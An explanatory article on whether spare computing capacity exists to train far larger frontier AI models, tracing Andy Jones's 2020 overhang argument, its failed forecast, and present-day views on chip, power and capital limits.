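# Whether a hardware overhang exists in today's frontier AI

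## What a hardware overhang is

A hardware overhang exists when someone could train a far larger artificial intelligence (AI) model than any trained so far, using chips, electricity and money already within reach, but has not done so. One exists today if a large technology company could train a model ten or a hundred times the size of the current record, should it decide to this month. In 2020 some writers thought there was clearly an overhang, because the companies with the money were spending hardly any of it on training. By 2026 many observers thought instead that chip output, electricity and capital were limiting the size of the largest models.

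Whether a hardware overhang exists affects how abruptly AI might improve. If there is spare computing capacity, a single company's decision to use it could suddenly increase the scale of its models. Otherwise, models can grow only about as fast as the supply of chips and power. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A great deal of hardware therefore lies outside the companies that train the largest models, but that doesn't settle whether there is an overhang, because much of this hardware is needed for other work and can't all simply be added to one project.

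### Two meanings of the term

Researchers use "hardware overhang" in several ways. The older meaning appears in *Hardware overhang* (2018), a short reference page from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting. It describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody writes the software. Owners can then switch hardware they acquired for other purposes to the new software, and the number of powerful AI systems quickly goes from zero to a great many. AI Impacts also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, and powerful AI stays rare for a time.

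*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still uses the term in that sense and applies it to present-day training. It says that if computing power limits training an AI more than running one, the end of training frees a large stock of chips, which can run many copies of the AI.

Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) popularised a second meaning. Jones wrote it shortly after OpenAI presented GPT-3, then a strikingly large language model. He described an overhang as a period in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but haven't, because no one has realised it is possible. When someone does realise this, the system they build is far more capable than anyone expected. Jones suspected that the world was already in such a period, because GPT-3 had cost so little compared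 with the budgets of the big technology companies.

The dispute over today's frontier models is about this second kind of overhang, unused capacity to train, and "overhang" has that meaning from here on. This definition is looser than Jones's in two ways. First, he wrote about transformative AI, but spare capacity only guarantees that someone could train a larger model, not how much better that model would be. Jones recognized this, and expected progress to slow to the pace of hardware improvements if a model a thousand times the size of GPT-3 was not obviously a rival to humans. Second, he thought the capacity was unused because nobody had noticed it. Everybody had noticed by 2026, so any overhang that remains must have some other cause, such as a company's preference for using its chips to serve paying customers or run research experiments.

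The two meanings are easy to confuse, but they can give opposite answers. Suppose a developer commits every chip it can obtain to a single training run. No capacity is left for a larger one, so there is no overhang in the training sense. But when the run ends, all those chips become available to run the finished model, which is a large overhang in the older sense.

*Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this debate took place, covers a further variant, in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. Better algorithms should be counted separately because they raise what a given amount of computation achieves without changing how much computation a given set of chips can perform.

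### What a training run is, and how to count it

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, chips feed it text in small pieces called tokens, compare its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes most of what modern AI can do to this simple process and writes that the many other techniques mostly harness the intelligence it produces.

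A training run is the continuous computation that produces one model. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, or FLOP. Four quantities determine it:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

A chip's peak speed is how fast it can compute when it never has to wait for data. Chips often do wait, for data from their own memory or from other chips, so a run achieves only a share of peak speed, called utilisation.

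The usual yardstick chip is Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI, in a study of how far training could scale by 2030, puts its peak at about 1e15 operations per second (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros) when it works with 16-bit numbers. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. At 35% utilisation, then, one H100 gets through

1e15 × 0.35 × 8.64e6 ≈ 3e21 FLOP

in a hundred days. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose developer disclosed the details, shows that 35% is a fair assumption. According to Epoch its training took 16,000 H100s and 72 days. At full speed those chips would have performed about 1e26 operations, and the run came to roughly 4e25, which works out at 40%.

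The formula also shows that a training run a hundred times larger would need more chips or faster ones. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so raising it from 35% gains less than a factor of three. Arithmetic on an H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but a developer can make that switch only once. Although Epoch found that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, stretching a run from a hundred days to a year multiplies its compute by less than four. Epoch thinks runs beyond a year are unlikely, because the developer would miss out on better methods found in the meantime. Together, these gains fall far short of a hundredfold.

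### What a larger run needs

An AI accelerator, such as the H100, starts as an advanced logic wafer, a disc of silicon on which a chip foundry prints the computing circuits. Most of these wafers come from TSMC in Taiwan. Memory makers supply stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's numbers close enough to the circuits to keep them supplied with data. A packaging process, mainly TSMC's CoWoS, then joins the circuits and the memory into a single unit. Epoch AI tracks three components in its data on chip production: wafers, packaging and memory.

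Finished accelerators need servers, networking fast enough for thousands of them to work on one model in sync, and a building with power and cooling. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but Epoch estimates that each one needs about 1,700 watts including supporting hardware, cooling and distribution losses. On that basis, the Llama 3.1 cluster needed 27 megawatts. The largest AI data centre that Epoch knew of in September 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. Its capital cost is $35 billion, or around $50,000 per H100 equivalent.

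Hardware inputs such as wafers, memory and powered buildings are poor substitutes for one another. Accelerators need memory as well as wafers, and they can't run without a powered building. The scarcest input limits the whole supply, and more of the others doesn't help until that shortage eases. So people who agree that the frontier is short of hardware can still disagree about which hardware is short.

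A training run also needs data and enough time for steps that the chips must carry out one after another, but neither looks likely to limit its size first. Epoch estimated that the data available by 2030 would support runs of at least 6e28 FLOP, and that unavoidable delays within training would cap runs somewhere above 3e30 FLOP. It expected electricity to run short first, then chip manufacturing.

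### The runs so far

An overhang is a gap between what someone could train and what someone has trained, so the actual record matters as much as the capacity. The table gives the main steps. Its last column applies the worked example above, and shows how many H100s would have to run for a hundred days at 35% utilisation to match each model. (GPT-3 and GPT-4 in fact came from older chips.)

| Model | Developer | Date | Training run, FLOP | H100s for 100 days |
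|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | about 3e23 | about 100 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | about 2e25 | about 7,000 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | about 4.6e26 | about 150,000 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5e26 | about 165,000 |

The four figures are not equally reliable. For GPT-3, OpenAI disclosed 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of 3.2e23. Jones's figures of $5 million of computing at $1,000 for each day of a quadrillion operations per second imply a similar total, about 4e23. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4's run. Epoch AI, in its list of models above 1e25 FLOP, estimated 2.1e25 from the likely hardware and duration, and marks the estimate as low-precision. Epoch is more confident in its figure for Grok 3, which is based on the training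 time, the available chips and statements by xAI and its founder, Elon Musk. Grok 3 was also the first model that Epoch put above 1e26. Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026, more than a year after its release.

The record for training compute rose about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, in a little over five years. That is somewhat more than fourfold a year, within the four- to sixfold range Epoch gives for frontier language models since 2020.

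Training compute did not grow steadily at every developer. Each new GPT had been about a hundred times larger than the one before, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed around 1e27 FLOP. It used far less. Epoch AI, which counts only the final run as training compute, concluded that GPT-5 took less than its predecessor GPT-4.5, though developing GPT-5 probably used more compute in total once experiments are included. OpenAI had not run out of chips, and its spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, preferred not to take the time for a bigger run. A small final run is therefore weak evidence of a hardware limit, and the record for training compute can stop rising because developers found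 a better use for their chips.

Public estimates of training compute become scarce after Grok 4. As of late November 2026, no published estimate was known for any closed frontier model of that year. If the largest training run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 3e27 FLOP by September 2026, and it may have done so unannounced. Informal guesses on internet forums put the year's largest models at a little over 1e27 FLOP, but they are calculated from assumed chip counts and training durations, and no developer has confirmed any of them.

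Developers and their observers publish measures of performance that cannot be converted into FLOP. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of capabilities, which combines the results of many tests. Later that month Pachocki published OpenAI's internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model can predict better because its developer used more computation or used the same amount more efficiently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who thinks efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

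For older closed models, Epoch could fall back on test scores, comparing them with those of models whose training it knew. Its estimates for models of known size were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. Epoch did not use this method for reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training alone would suggest. Most frontier models are now reasoning models. A hundredfold overhang, as some claimed in 2020, would be detectable despite errors this large, but a two- or threefold one might not be.

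## The 2020 argument that technology companies spent far too little on training

In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, published in July 2020, Andy Jones argued that the world was probably in an overhang. He predicted that GPT-3 would, within months, prompt Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects a hundred times larger.

### The calculation

Jones took an estimate of $5 million for the computing that trained GPT-3 and guessed that salaries added perhaps another $10 million. He reckoned that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on long-lived assets such as data centres, for a total of $120 billion, which he called very roughly $100 billion. At GPT-3's prices, a model a hundred times larger would need about $500 million of computing. Jones allowed for $1 billion or more, which was only about 1% of what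 the three companies spent in a year. Waymo was already raising $2 billion at a time for self-driving cars, a technology that Jones thought was much further from the market.

He also thought that computing could become a good deal cheaper. His unit was the petaflop/s-day, the work a machine does in a day at a quadrillion (1e15) operations per second, which is 8.64e19 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3,640 of these. The $5 million estimate assumed Nvidia V100s, a data centre chip of the time, at $10,000 each and 30 trillion operations per second. Reaching a quadrillion operations per second takes 33 of them, and spreading their price over a year of use gives

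33 × $10,000 ÷ 365 ≈ $900 per petaflop/s-day

which Jones rounded to $1,000. He then did the same sum for the RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card that cost about $1,000 and had a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores, circuits that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks. Eight of those cards cost $8,000, and the price falls to roughly $25.

Jones treated $25 per petaflop/s-day as a floor and didn't expect anyone to get computing that cheaply, because he reasoned that someone would otherwise have built GPT-3 much sooner. The higher price, $1,000, was forty times as much, so closing even part of the gap would let a budget buy much more computing. Neither price includes electricity, networking or buildings. He concluded that existing technology spending could plausibly support models 100 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 in the very near term. He put the cost of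 a thousandfold model at $1 billion, which requires a price of about $275 per petaflop/s-day. At $1,000, the model would cost $3.6 billion, still a small part of $100 billion.

From there, Jones's argument was openly speculative. If a model a thousand times larger was clearly better than people at a wide range of work, he expected investors to keep paying for larger ones until the largest cost a substantial share of world output. A $1 trillion budget would allow another thousandfold increase. Jones doubted that markets could organise spending on that scale but thought a government might, because the Apollo programme had taken a comparable share of the economy.

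### The limits Jones considered

Jones considered several obstacles, besides funding, to a larger training run. The most awkward for his argument came from OpenAI's research on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and the computation used to train it. The formulas suggested that the trend would break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 had used. Jones wondered whether this was because the experiments used short passages of 1,024 tokens, and said he might have misunderstood the result.

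In the comments under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, one reader argued that GPT-3 was therefore already near its ceiling, and that data would limit the next model before computing did. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that the point of the predicted breakdown was very vague and could be anywhere from 10,000 to 1 million petaflop/s-days. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 240,000 petaflop/s-days and Grok 3 about 5 million, so the predicted breakdown did not stop developers from training larger models.

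Jones was less worried about data. Under the scaling laws of the time, the amount of text a model needed grew with the square root of the computing used to train it. A training run with a thousand times GPT-3's computing would need about 32 times its 300 billion tokens, or roughly 10 trillion. The world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that, and books are a small fraction of what people write.

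Jones was more cautious about two engineering problems. The first was that GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and its design meant that the computation needed for longer passages rose with the square of their length. The second was networking, because linking 500,000 V100s is a different challenge from linking 500. He said he didn't know enough about distributed training to judge how serious this was. He expected researchers to solve both problems, though perhaps not within months.

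The argument also faced commercial objections. Trained models have no protection like a drug patent, so if many companies built large ones, competition could drive the profit towards zero and nobody would want to spend $1 billion on one. Jones thought this would matter little while there was so much human work for the models to take over. A larger model would also cost more to run. He estimated that GPT-3 produced 500 pages of text for a dollar, which implies $2 a page for a model a thousand times larger, still cheap compared with a human writer.

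Another reader thought Jones had underestimated the cost of training itself, because researchers normally train a model many times to find good settings. Gwern answered that OpenAI seemed to have trained the full-sized GPT-3 only once, since the scaling laws let it choose the settings from experiments on small models. Because of the expense, OpenAI had even declined to retrain the model to fix a known flaw in its data.

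### Chips were scarcer than money

The argument is weakest in Jones's paragraph on hardware supply. He calculated that training GPT-3 had taken about 500 GPU-years (500 V100s running for a year), and that these chips would cost $5 million, or about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data centre sales. The table extends his figures to larger models, assuming the same chips at the same price.

| Size relative to GPT-3 | V100s running for a year | Cost of the chips | Share of the three companies' yearly spending | Share of Nvidia's data centre sales |
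|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | $5 million | 0.005% | 1% of one quarter |
| 100 | 50,000 | $500 million | 0.5% | one full quarter |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | $5 billion | 5% | ten quarters |

The companies could easily afford a hundredfold run, but it would have used everything that Nvidia sold to data centres in three months. Jones wrote that a hundredfold scale-up by several companies could saturate the supply, and that Nvidia would find it hard to raise production in a matter of months. But he treated this as only one of several possible obstacles, when by his own numbers it ruled out several companies doing such runs at once on the schedule he proposed.

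A faster schedule would have made the shortage worse. The table assumes that each run lasts a year, so a company that started one the day Jones published would have finished in July 2021. To finish in a hundred days, it would have needed more than three and a half times as many chips, about 180,000, or most of a year's output.

These numbers are rough. The 1% is Jones's own figure and implies quarterly sales of about $500 million. If Nvidia sold twice that, a hundredfold run would have taken half a quarter's output, which is still a very large order from a single customer. The companies also already owned many accelerators, and Google designed its own, called TPUs. A determined company could probably have assembled enough hardware for a hundredfold run, given time. A thousandfold run would have taken two and a half years of Nvidia's data centre output, which no company could have bought in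 2020.

### Why the companies did not spend the money

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he wrote in 2020 and has since updated, Gwern thought the obstacle that kept anyone from placing the order was "less hardware than human". The scaling hypothesis is the idea that once researchers have a suitable design for a neural network, they can get increasingly intelligent behaviour simply by making the network larger and training it on more data. He thought OpenAI's leading researchers believed this and their rivals did not.

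Google's two AI laboratories, in Gwern's view, doubted scale for different reasons. Google Brain was too practical, and too interested in work it could soon put into products such as Google Translate, to spend heavily on a speculative idea. DeepMind wanted to build human-level AI, but he thought it expected to do so by inventing a suitable algorithm for each of the brain's abilities, one at a time, and that size would matter only after somebody had found the right algorithm. OpenAI had neither DeepMind's funding nor its staff and could not have won by the same method, so it lost little by betting on scale. Gwern wrote that the others had the money and the chips but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

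DeepMind's record supports Gwern on the hardware. Epoch AI found that the first two models to exceed 1e23 FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, Go-playing systems that DeepMind published in 2017. According to Gwern, GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A Google company had therefore carried out a training run of roughly GPT-3's size three years before OpenAI did. A shortage of chips cannot be why Google didn't build GPT-3 first, though it could have prevented Google from building something a hundred times larger.

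Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, has since given an account close to Gwern's. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, Brin (2025) said that Google "for sure messed up" by underinvesting and not taking the subject seriously enough about eight years earlier, when its researchers published the transformer, the design on which GPT-3 and its successors rely. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, a news report on the talk, quotes him as saying that Google "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute". He also said Google was afraid to offer the public a chatbot that would say dumb things, a reason that Gwern's 2020 explanation leaves out. Brin was speaking with hindsight, and about 2017 more than 2020, but he had no obvious motive to make Google look slower than it was.

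Some readers of Jones's post thought Google might be right not to spend more. One doubted that GPT-3 would do much for a product like Gmail, where a cheaper model could already suggest text, and thought the research money was better spent looking for improved designs. Gwern replied that better representations of text ought to be worth billions to Google's search and advertising businesses. Another reader put the chance that Google was right at 30% or more, but said a company would still be mad not to bet $1 billion on the remaining 70%.

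Gwern thought that GPT-3 had used only a small part of the available overhang, as much as a small industrial research budget could buy. A tenth of what a drug company loses on one failed product would have paid for far more. He did not claim that the overhang was large enough to reach human ability. In a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he extrapolated GPT-3's error rate, "irresponsibly" by his own description, and estimated that predicting text as well as a person would take about 2.2 million times as much computing as GPT-3, at a cost of around $10 trillion in 2020 prices.

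### What happened to the forecast

The hundredfold projects did not appear. Gwern noted that by late October 2020, nobody besides OpenAI had trained a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which predated GPT-3 and had a tenth as many parameters.

Nine months after Jones published *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a reader asked whether he had changed his mind. Jones replied in the comments that he now found the post "pretty 'shrill'" and that reality had fallen well short of his fears. He still thought there was a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months, the longest period he thought "months" could mean, but that a hundredfold increase in that time was very unlikely. He said he had wrongly assumed that other people would react to GPT-3 roughly as he had. He had dropped what he was doing to work on AI safety and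 knew of nobody else who had done the same.

Jones still thought there was an overhang, and that it was orders of magnitude wide because companies could run AI projects on vastly larger budgets. But he had underestimated how hard it would be to persuade the people who controlled those budgets. He added that he was not unhappy about this.

The larger models did come eventually. The table divides Epoch AI's estimates of training compute by the 3.2e23 FLOP of GPT-3.

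| Model | Developer | Date | Size relative to GPT-3 | Years after Jones's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | about 65 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | about 155 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | about 120 | 4.0 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | about 1,400 | 4.6 |

GPT-4 was also the first model of any kind trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, so nobody is known to have used much more than thirty times GPT-3's training compute before 2023. The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini are imprecise, and GPT-4 may itself have used a hundred times GPT-3's compute. Release dates also slightly overstate the delay, because developers test a model for months after training it. But no plausible correction would make the forecast right. Google and Facebook (now Meta), the two companies Jones named, took more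 than three years and four years respectively to reach a hundred times GPT-3's compute.

### Belief, lead time and supply

The timing of events at Google gives a good deal of support to Gwern's view that the delay came from disbelief, but disbelief does not explain all of it. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a follow-up from May 2022, Gwern reported that DeepMind and Google Brain were making scale a priority. Yet he expected $10 million training runs to become an ordinary expense over the following two years, and Jones had been talking about $1 billion. Researchers had accepted that larger models worked better well before anyone was ready to pay for a hundredfold increase.

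Gwern also predicted in 2022 that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later marked this prediction as his most important mistake. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and its popularity panicked the large companies into changing course. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered Google Brain and DeepMind to merge and told DeepMind to concentrate on a competitor, which became Gemini. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra about a year after ChatGPT appeared. Google's hundredfold model came 3.4 years after Jones's post, but for more than two of those years Google's management had not treated the matter as urgent.

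A year is a short lead time, though, and Google could move that fast partly because it had been buying and building hardware in the meantime. If its management had panicked in July 2020, it would have started with much less hardware. In May 2022 Gwern was still waiting for the big investments by Google, DeepMind and Facebook in new TPUs and GPUs to come online. He also described a GPU shortage that "grinds on", in which many people had never managed to get an A100, the successor to the V100, and five-year-old V100s were still in heavy use.

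OpenAI is the better test because it believed in scale and still took almost three years to follow GPT-3 with a model about 65 times larger, so disbelief inside the company can't explain the delay. Money was probably part of the reason. OpenAI had no rich parent company and, as Gwern describes, had to create a for-profit subsidiary to attract investors, who may have needed convincing themselves. The rest of the delay must have come from engineering and obtaining chips, but no public record is precise enough to show how much each contributed.

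Chip supply matters most for the thousandfold runs. Training Grok 3 would have taken about 490,000 V100s running for a year at the speed Jones assumed, which on his figures is nearly ten quarters of Nvidia's data centre sales. No company could have trained that model in 2020 or 2021, however convinced it was. xAI could train it later because chips had become much faster and Nvidia was making many more of them.

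A hundredfold model could have been built much earlier than it was, but not as early as Jones feared. If one company had believed him at once and bought a quarter of Nvidia's data centre output from then on, it would have had its 50,000 V100s by the summer of 2021 and finished a year-long run on them in the summer of 2022. That is about a year and a half before Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but two years after Jones wrote that the projects were months away.

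## Three answers given today

Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI hardware, so the unspent budgets Jones based his argument on have largely gone. People who ask whether any spare capacity remains give three main answers. Some think AI has nearly used up what the chip industry can spare. Others point out that most AI chips are outside the leading laboratories, which could still acquire them. The rest think that much larger models are physically possible, but that developers and their suppliers expand only as fast as they are willing to risk the money.

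### The chip industry has little left to spare

In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts newsletter, May 2026), Steve Newman compares AI with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines. AI had similar advantages in late 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI designs. A huge amount of digital text was already available for training. Most office work was already done on computers, where software could take it over.

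Newman uses "overhang" for all of this, not only for spare capacity to train a larger model. The hardware part consisted of factories that were making something else, rather than idle chips, so AI companies could draw on it only as fast as those factories switched over. Newman says the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022 and that it doubles every seven months. Doubling at that rate would give only about 170-fold growth over the same period, so either growth was much faster at first or the two figures measure different things.

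This kind of growth has to end. A product that uses 1% of a factory's output can grow a hundredfold before anyone needs to build another factory, but one that uses 60% can't double without a new one. Newman cites a common expectation that AI will use most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing by 2030, and one analyst's forecast that it will use most memory production this year. AI agents, which can work for hours on a single request, have already pushed demand for computing above supply.

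Newman writes that the overhang effect "may peter out over the next few years". He expects the shortage to slow progress but not stop it, because companies are building new chip factories and researchers keep finding ways to get more from each chip.

In *Dylan Patel*, a podcast interview from March 2026, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis went further. Patel said that there was no production left to move from phones and PCs to AI, since Nvidia was already the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. He thinks that chips have replaced power as the main limit, because a chip factory takes two or three years to build and a data centre less than one. His firm sells data on the supply chain, so he benefits when people worry about shortages. (Asked how much capacity Google would have by the end of next year, he replied "Buy my data".)

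Patel's claim that nothing is left to move is too strong even by his own firm's figures. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, which SemiAnalysis published a day earlier, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate that about 40% of the wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process still go mainly into phones and ordinary processors. They suggest that falling phone sales could free some of those wafers for AI chips, but they agree with Patel that hyperscalers would spend more if the silicon were available.

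Executives have said much the same. In *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 Stratechery article, the technology analyst Ben Thompson quotes managers at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta who all told investors that demand exceeded their capacity. They had a motive to say so, because it justifies their spending. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said cloud companies had told him that they had arranged their power supply years before and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. Scarcity supports TSMC's prices, but Wei was also admitting that his company was holding its customers back, which makes his account more credible than most.

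The weak point of this position is that much of its evidence concerns inference. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. But its ranges for current supply and demand overlap, and Epoch calls the estimates highly uncertain. A developer short of chips for its customers could also train a larger model by serving fewer customers. It would count against Newman and Patel if a company trained a model far above the trend without buying a matching number of new chips, or if chip rental prices fell for a long time.

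### Most AI chips are outside the leading laboratories

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that the five best-resourced developers can increase their computing power faster than the chip supply grows for some years, because they probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power and can take a larger share. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In Epoch's illustration, Anthropic and OpenAI start with a combined 20% of the total and both growth rates continue, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

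Despite his view of the supply, Patel says that AI laboratories can get more chips by outbidding the many customers whose one- to three-year rental contracts will expire. He thought Anthropic would grow from two or two and a half gigawatts in March to five or six by the end of 2026, far more than it had originally planned. A developer can also take over a whole site from a rival. Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. According to Newman, xAI could not make use of the site. At 35% utilisation, it could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about 55 days.

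Redistribution could support only a limited overhang, though. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025, so obtaining every one would have increased its supply only seven- to tenfold. That is well short of the hundredfold gap people discussed in 2020, and no company could get close to all of them. Epoch warns that other customers hold much of the remainder under long-term contracts, and that winning a larger share may be very difficult and expensive. Google and Meta also use many of their chips to recommend videos and adverts, a profitable business they have little reason to interrupt.

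The starting estimate is also uncertain. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave new central figures for the five developers, which add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. This is 38% of the world total if new chips take three months to enter service, but about half if they take six.

A better test is whether Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of the world's computing power keeps growing. If it stops at a quarter while they are still trying to buy more, then the other three quarters were never really available to them.

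### Investors and suppliers expand in steps

Epoch AI's 2024 study of how far training could scale by 2030 mostly covered what was technically possible, and left open whether developers would be willing to pay for it. In 2025 Epoch argued that uncertainty about returns would slow the growth of computing power. The second phase of Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold increase would cost at least $10 trillion. Even an investor who believed in larger models would prefer to pay for a tenfold increase and see what the resulting products earned before deciding on the next one. Each step also takes longer than the last, because developers have to wait for chips, then for data centres, and eventually for new chip factories. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted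 with disbelief.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the same problem from the buyer's side on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year, to an annual rate of about $10 billion. If this continued, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and since data centres take a year or two to build, Anthropic would have to order computing power well before then. Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion of computing a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He therefore bought less and accepted that he might have to turn customers away. Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of its competitors, so he had an interest in presenting caution as good management.

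Going by his own figures, Amodei seems to have been limited by supply as well as caution. He put the cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so $1 trillion a year would pay for 67 to 100 gigawatts. But he expected the whole industry to build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and 30 to 40 in 2027, so nobody could have sold him that much. When asked why he had not ordered $10 trillion of computing, he said first that "it can't be produced" and then that a year's delay in revenue would ruin him.

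At more realistic levels, caution probably did limit what Anthropic bought. Patel thinks it ended up with less computing power than OpenAI because it signed fewer contracts, and that it then had to look for more at short notice from providers it would once have avoided. Albergotti (2026) reports in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that people at several frontier laboratories feared in the spring that they had spent too little.

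The argument is more convincing when applied to the companies that make the chips. In *TSMC Risk*, Thompson points out that TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT appeared. He blames the 2026 chip shortage on that decision, because a new factory takes two or three years to build. TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, which Wei said made him "very nervous" and would add almost nothing to that year's output. He has good reason to be nervous, because most of a chip foundry's costs are in its factories and it has to pay them whether or not the orders arrive.

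Money can't undo that reluctance quickly. According to Patel, Google asked TSMC for more capacity towards the end of 2025, and TSMC could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026. Patel inferred this from supply-chain data and admits that the narrative is his own. If it is accurate, one of the world's richest companies was willing to pay for more chips and still couldn't get all it wanted. Such shortages are compatible with Thompson's argument while the factories are being built, but they would count against it if they were just as severe several years after TSMC and its suppliers had started spending freely.

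### Where the answers conflict

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as feasible. A developer that wants a larger training run this month can only reassign its own chips or take over somebody else's, the possibility Epoch examines. The feasibility of a run in 2027 depends on the output of factories that already exist, as Newman and Patel stress. By 2029, chip supply will depend on what TSMC and others decide to build now, which concerns Thompson. All of them could be right about their own period. A full definition also has to settle whether a run is feasible if the developer would have to cut off its customers to complete it.

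Other differences are factual. Amodei expects the industry's yearly additions to keep roughly tripling, and estimated in his head that they might reach 300 gigawatts in 2029. Patel thinks factories will be able to make at most 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030, even if they make nothing else. He bases this limit on the supply of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and he expects it to raise its output from about 70 a year to little more than 100. Patel says ASML's suppliers have not tried to expand massively. The ceiling might rise if they did, although he thinks they would need years. Even his 200 gigawatts is about ten times what he expects data centre operators to install in America in 2026.

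They also disagree about whether power or money would run short first if chips became plentiful. Epoch's 2024 study found that electricity would, while Patel thinks the industry can find enough generators of some kind. Money may be harder to find. Epoch expects yearly spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, and says that capital spending already takes most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading this investment. Once the top developers had absorbed everyone else's chips, they would have to more than double that yearly spending every year to keep their computing power growing fourfold annually. Epoch thinks this is possible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

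The last question is how much of its computing power a developer would give to one model. Amodei expects companies to settle on using around half for training and research together. Raising the share from 50% to 70% makes a model only 1.4 times larger, and since each increase in size brings a smaller improvement, he thinks the money might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. Epoch likewise estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and research includes many experiments besides the final training run. But this split is a commercial choice. If OpenAI had used all of its roughly 1.7 million H100 equivalents to train a single model at the end of 2025, at 35% utilisation, it could have performed about 5e27 FLOP in a hundred days. That is ten times as much computation as Grok 4's training run, but OpenAI would have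 had to take ChatGPT offline for the whole period.

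## How the gap between actual and feasible runs is measured

A convenient measure of the gap is the slack, which is the largest feasible training run divided by the largest actual one. The slack is 1 when nobody could beat the current record, and 100 when somebody could do a run 100 times as large. OpenAI had a tenfold overhang at the end of 2025 if taking ChatGPT offline for a hundred days counts as feasible, but not otherwise.

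The largest actual run has a definite size, though developers rarely publish it, but the size of the largest feasible run depends on who would carry it out, what resources they could use and how long they would have to prepare.

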